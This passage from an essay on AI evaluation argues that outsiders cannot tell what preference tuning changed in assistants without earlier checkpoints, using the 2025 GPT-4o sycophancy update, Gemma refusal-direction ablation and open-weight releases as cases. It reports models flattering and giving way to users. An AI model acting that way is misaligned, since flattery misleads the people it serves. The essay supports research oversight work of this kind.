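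OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own reward design. But it said only that the changes "may have played a part", and outsiders can't test that because they would need the model from before the update, the new reward, the primary reward and the other changes. With three changes, testing every combination takes $2^3 = 8$ training runs, or 32 with four random seeds for each. OpenAI has not published such an experiment, so how much the thumbs reward contributed is unknown.

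Outsiders can use users' saved conversations to show that the update flattered people, but not to tell why. Real users may like flattery, as the thumbs data would suggest, or the update may have removed something that had restrained a tendency already present after SFT. In the first case, a developer would change how it uses ratings, and in the second it would also have to look at its SFT data.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API four days later. The last dated GPT-4o versions in the API, from August and November 2024, predate the update, and OpenAI has scheduled their shutdown for January 14, 2027.

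### Three kinds of special access

Companies sometimes give selected outsiders more access to their models than the public gets. Only some arrangements include the base model, which is the only checkpoint from before all post-training.

A helpful-only model has had post-training but little or no training to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators use it to test what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. It has usually been trained on example answers and on preferences about helpfulness, so it already has any sycophancy that came from that training.

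Outside filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers. Switching them off can change what reaches the user, but the model's weights stay the same, so comparing a product with and without its filters shows the effect of the filters, not of preference training.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* roughly illustrates how much a model without refusals can differ from a base model. It compares three versions of Gemma 3 27B: the base model, the finished model, and the finished model with the direction in its activations that produces refusals removed. The researchers injected a thought into each version and asked whether it detected one. The two post-trained versions received a weaker injection than the one used in the DPO experiments, where the finished model scored +38.2.

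| Gemma 3 27B | Reports a thought when there is one | Reports a thought when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Finished model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Finished model, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model's reports carried no information. Removing refusals from the finished model did not reproduce that result and instead made the model better at the task. Someone who used the version without refusals as the "before" checkpoint would wrongly conclude that post-training had suppressed an ability it had actually created. Deleting the refusal direction afterwards also differs from never training a model to refuse, so a real helpful-only model might behave differently.

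Some vetted access programmes do not include earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* offers approved organisations the company's mainline models for legitimate work in the life sciences, so it does not help anyone study what preference tuning changed.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model without refusals, if one exists. The evaluators use this access to assess severe risks. A helpful-only model suits that purpose, so a company could meet the request in full without showing anyone a base or SFT checkpoint.

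Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Unlike customers, these evaluators could run the SFT checkpoint and the finished model on the same prompts, or read the preference data and the instructions given to raters. The terms would have to give them the right to use earlier checkpoints, because the model about to be released provides only the "after" side of the comparison, and the right to publish the results even if they are unflattering. The company would also need to have kept those checkpoints.

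### Open weights without a base model

Even when a developer publishes a model's final weights, outsiders may not have the earlier checkpoints they need for a before-and-after comparison. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, without their base models. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3 32B, although it published base models for some other sizes. Google published the base version of Gemma 3 27B, but no supervised checkpoint and not enough of its recipe for others to reproduce the later training stages.

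Researchers can inspect the activations of gpt-oss, fine-tune it and calculate the probability of any answer, none of which is possible through a chat window. But without an earlier checkpoint, they cannot work out what preference training rewarded or how much post-training changed the weights. Outsiders with the weights of gpt-oss can therefore learn little more about what preference tuning changed than paying customers of a closed model can.

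### What researchers can use instead

#### Successive versions

Outsiders can catch regressions by comparing successive released versions of an assistant, without the developer's help. If researchers had run a fixed set of prompts on ChatGPT every week, they could have measured the April 2025 change as it happened. By then, GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since launch, as Willison notes. The API kept only three dated versions from 2024.

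Comparing two released versions of a model reveals little about what each training stage did. Both versions have been through SFT and preference training, and the developer may also have changed the base model, the data or the system prompt between them. The later version may not descend from the earlier one. If a company trains each update from the base model again, the two versions are separate fine-tunes of the same base, like Zephyr and Mistral 7B Instruct.

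Researchers using this method have to collect answers before a version is retired. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down. Saved answers remain useful only if researchers also saved the prompts, settings and dated version name, since names such as "latest" refer to different models over time.

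#### Developers' own reports

Developers have the earlier checkpoints and can publish valuable findings about them. Perez and colleagues' work on Anthropic's models, OpenAI's calibration result and the account of the GPT-4o update all came from the companies that trained the models. Two of these describe unfavorable results of the company's own training, so it would be wrong to dismiss such reports as advertising.

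The company decides which of these comparisons to run and which to publish. The three examples cover different behaviours, in different models, at different levels of detail, and none gives outsiders the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints' answers to the same prompts. The dispute over base models shows how much this matters even when everyone is acting in good faith. Perez could answer a reader's question about the zero-step checkpoint, and nostalgebraist could publish code, but neither could settle the disagreement without the other side's models.

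#### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers can use small open models to do every experiment that closed models rule out. For example, the ability to detect injected thoughts was first seen in Anthropic's Claude models, especially Opus 4 and 4.1, and later found in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has Anthropic staff among its authors, but it uses OLMo to compare training stages. The result shows that DPO can produce the ability, which makes it more likely that Claude's ability has the same origin but does not prove it.

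Open models used as stand-ins give conflicting results on sycophancy. At the preference stage, it fell 5.8 points in Tülu 3 and rose 20 points in OLMo 3, though on different tests. If a closed assistant gives way 50% of the time today, these changes would put its SFT checkpoint anywhere from 30% to 56%. Preference tuning could therefore have made the assistant much more sycophantic or slightly less so.

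Models also differ in size. The main experiments by Yao and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They repeated some measurements on base and released models of up to 72 billion and found that a user's claim moved the larger models' answers by similar amounts. This suggests that size matters little between 8 and 72 billion parameters in the two families tested, at least for multiple-choice questions about facts. On questions of opinion, Perez and colleagues found that the effect grew with model size.

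Stand-in models are more reliable for showing that an effect can happen than for estimating its size in another model. Blank and colleagues' experiments, for example, suggest asking a closed developer which models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, and how often each model gives in to users. The company could answer without releasing any weights.

### Reasons to withhold, and a case for controlled access

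Developers have several reasons to keep earlier checkpoints private. The reasons OpenAI has published concern cost and demand. Another is safety, because a base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the risk grows with its abilities. Competitors could also build their own assistants on a strong base model.

The safety argument for withholding checkpoints is weaker for the SFT checkpoint than for the base model. SFT data usually includes examples of refusals, and in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 the SFT checkpoints did better on safety tests than the DPO checkpoints. A closed developer may leave more of its safety training to later stages, so this needs checking for each model. Still, concern about releasing an unrestrained base model isn't a reason to withhold every earlier checkpoint.

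Vetted access could also deal with much of the risk. OpenAI already vets applicants who want to use its models for biology, asking about their organisation and intended use, because the models could help someone do harm. Its handling of code-davinci-002 and GPT-4's base model shows that it can serve an unreleased checkpoint to a small group. That group's experience shows that a better arrangement would include a fixed period of access, token probabilities as well as text, and permission, agreed at the start, to publish outputs.

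An easier option is for the company to run outsiders' tests itself. Gao's comment on GPT-4's base model was an informal version of this, and it added a useful data point without giving outsiders access to the weights. Researchers could get more than a single unsupported number by sending the company their prompts and scoring code and having it return the model's answer to every item, with its probability. They could also ask the company to run the same code on an open model, where they could check the results themselves.

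Such a test would be small. With 1,500 prompts and answers of 500 tokens, two checkpoints would write 1.5 million tokens, which would cost $3 at the $2 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for davinci-002. A frontier model costs more to run, and the staff time to load an old checkpoint and review the request would cost far more than the computing, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training the model. The company could also publish a checksum of its SFT checkpoint when it releases an assistant, so that an evaluator given access a year later could confirm that the file had not changed.
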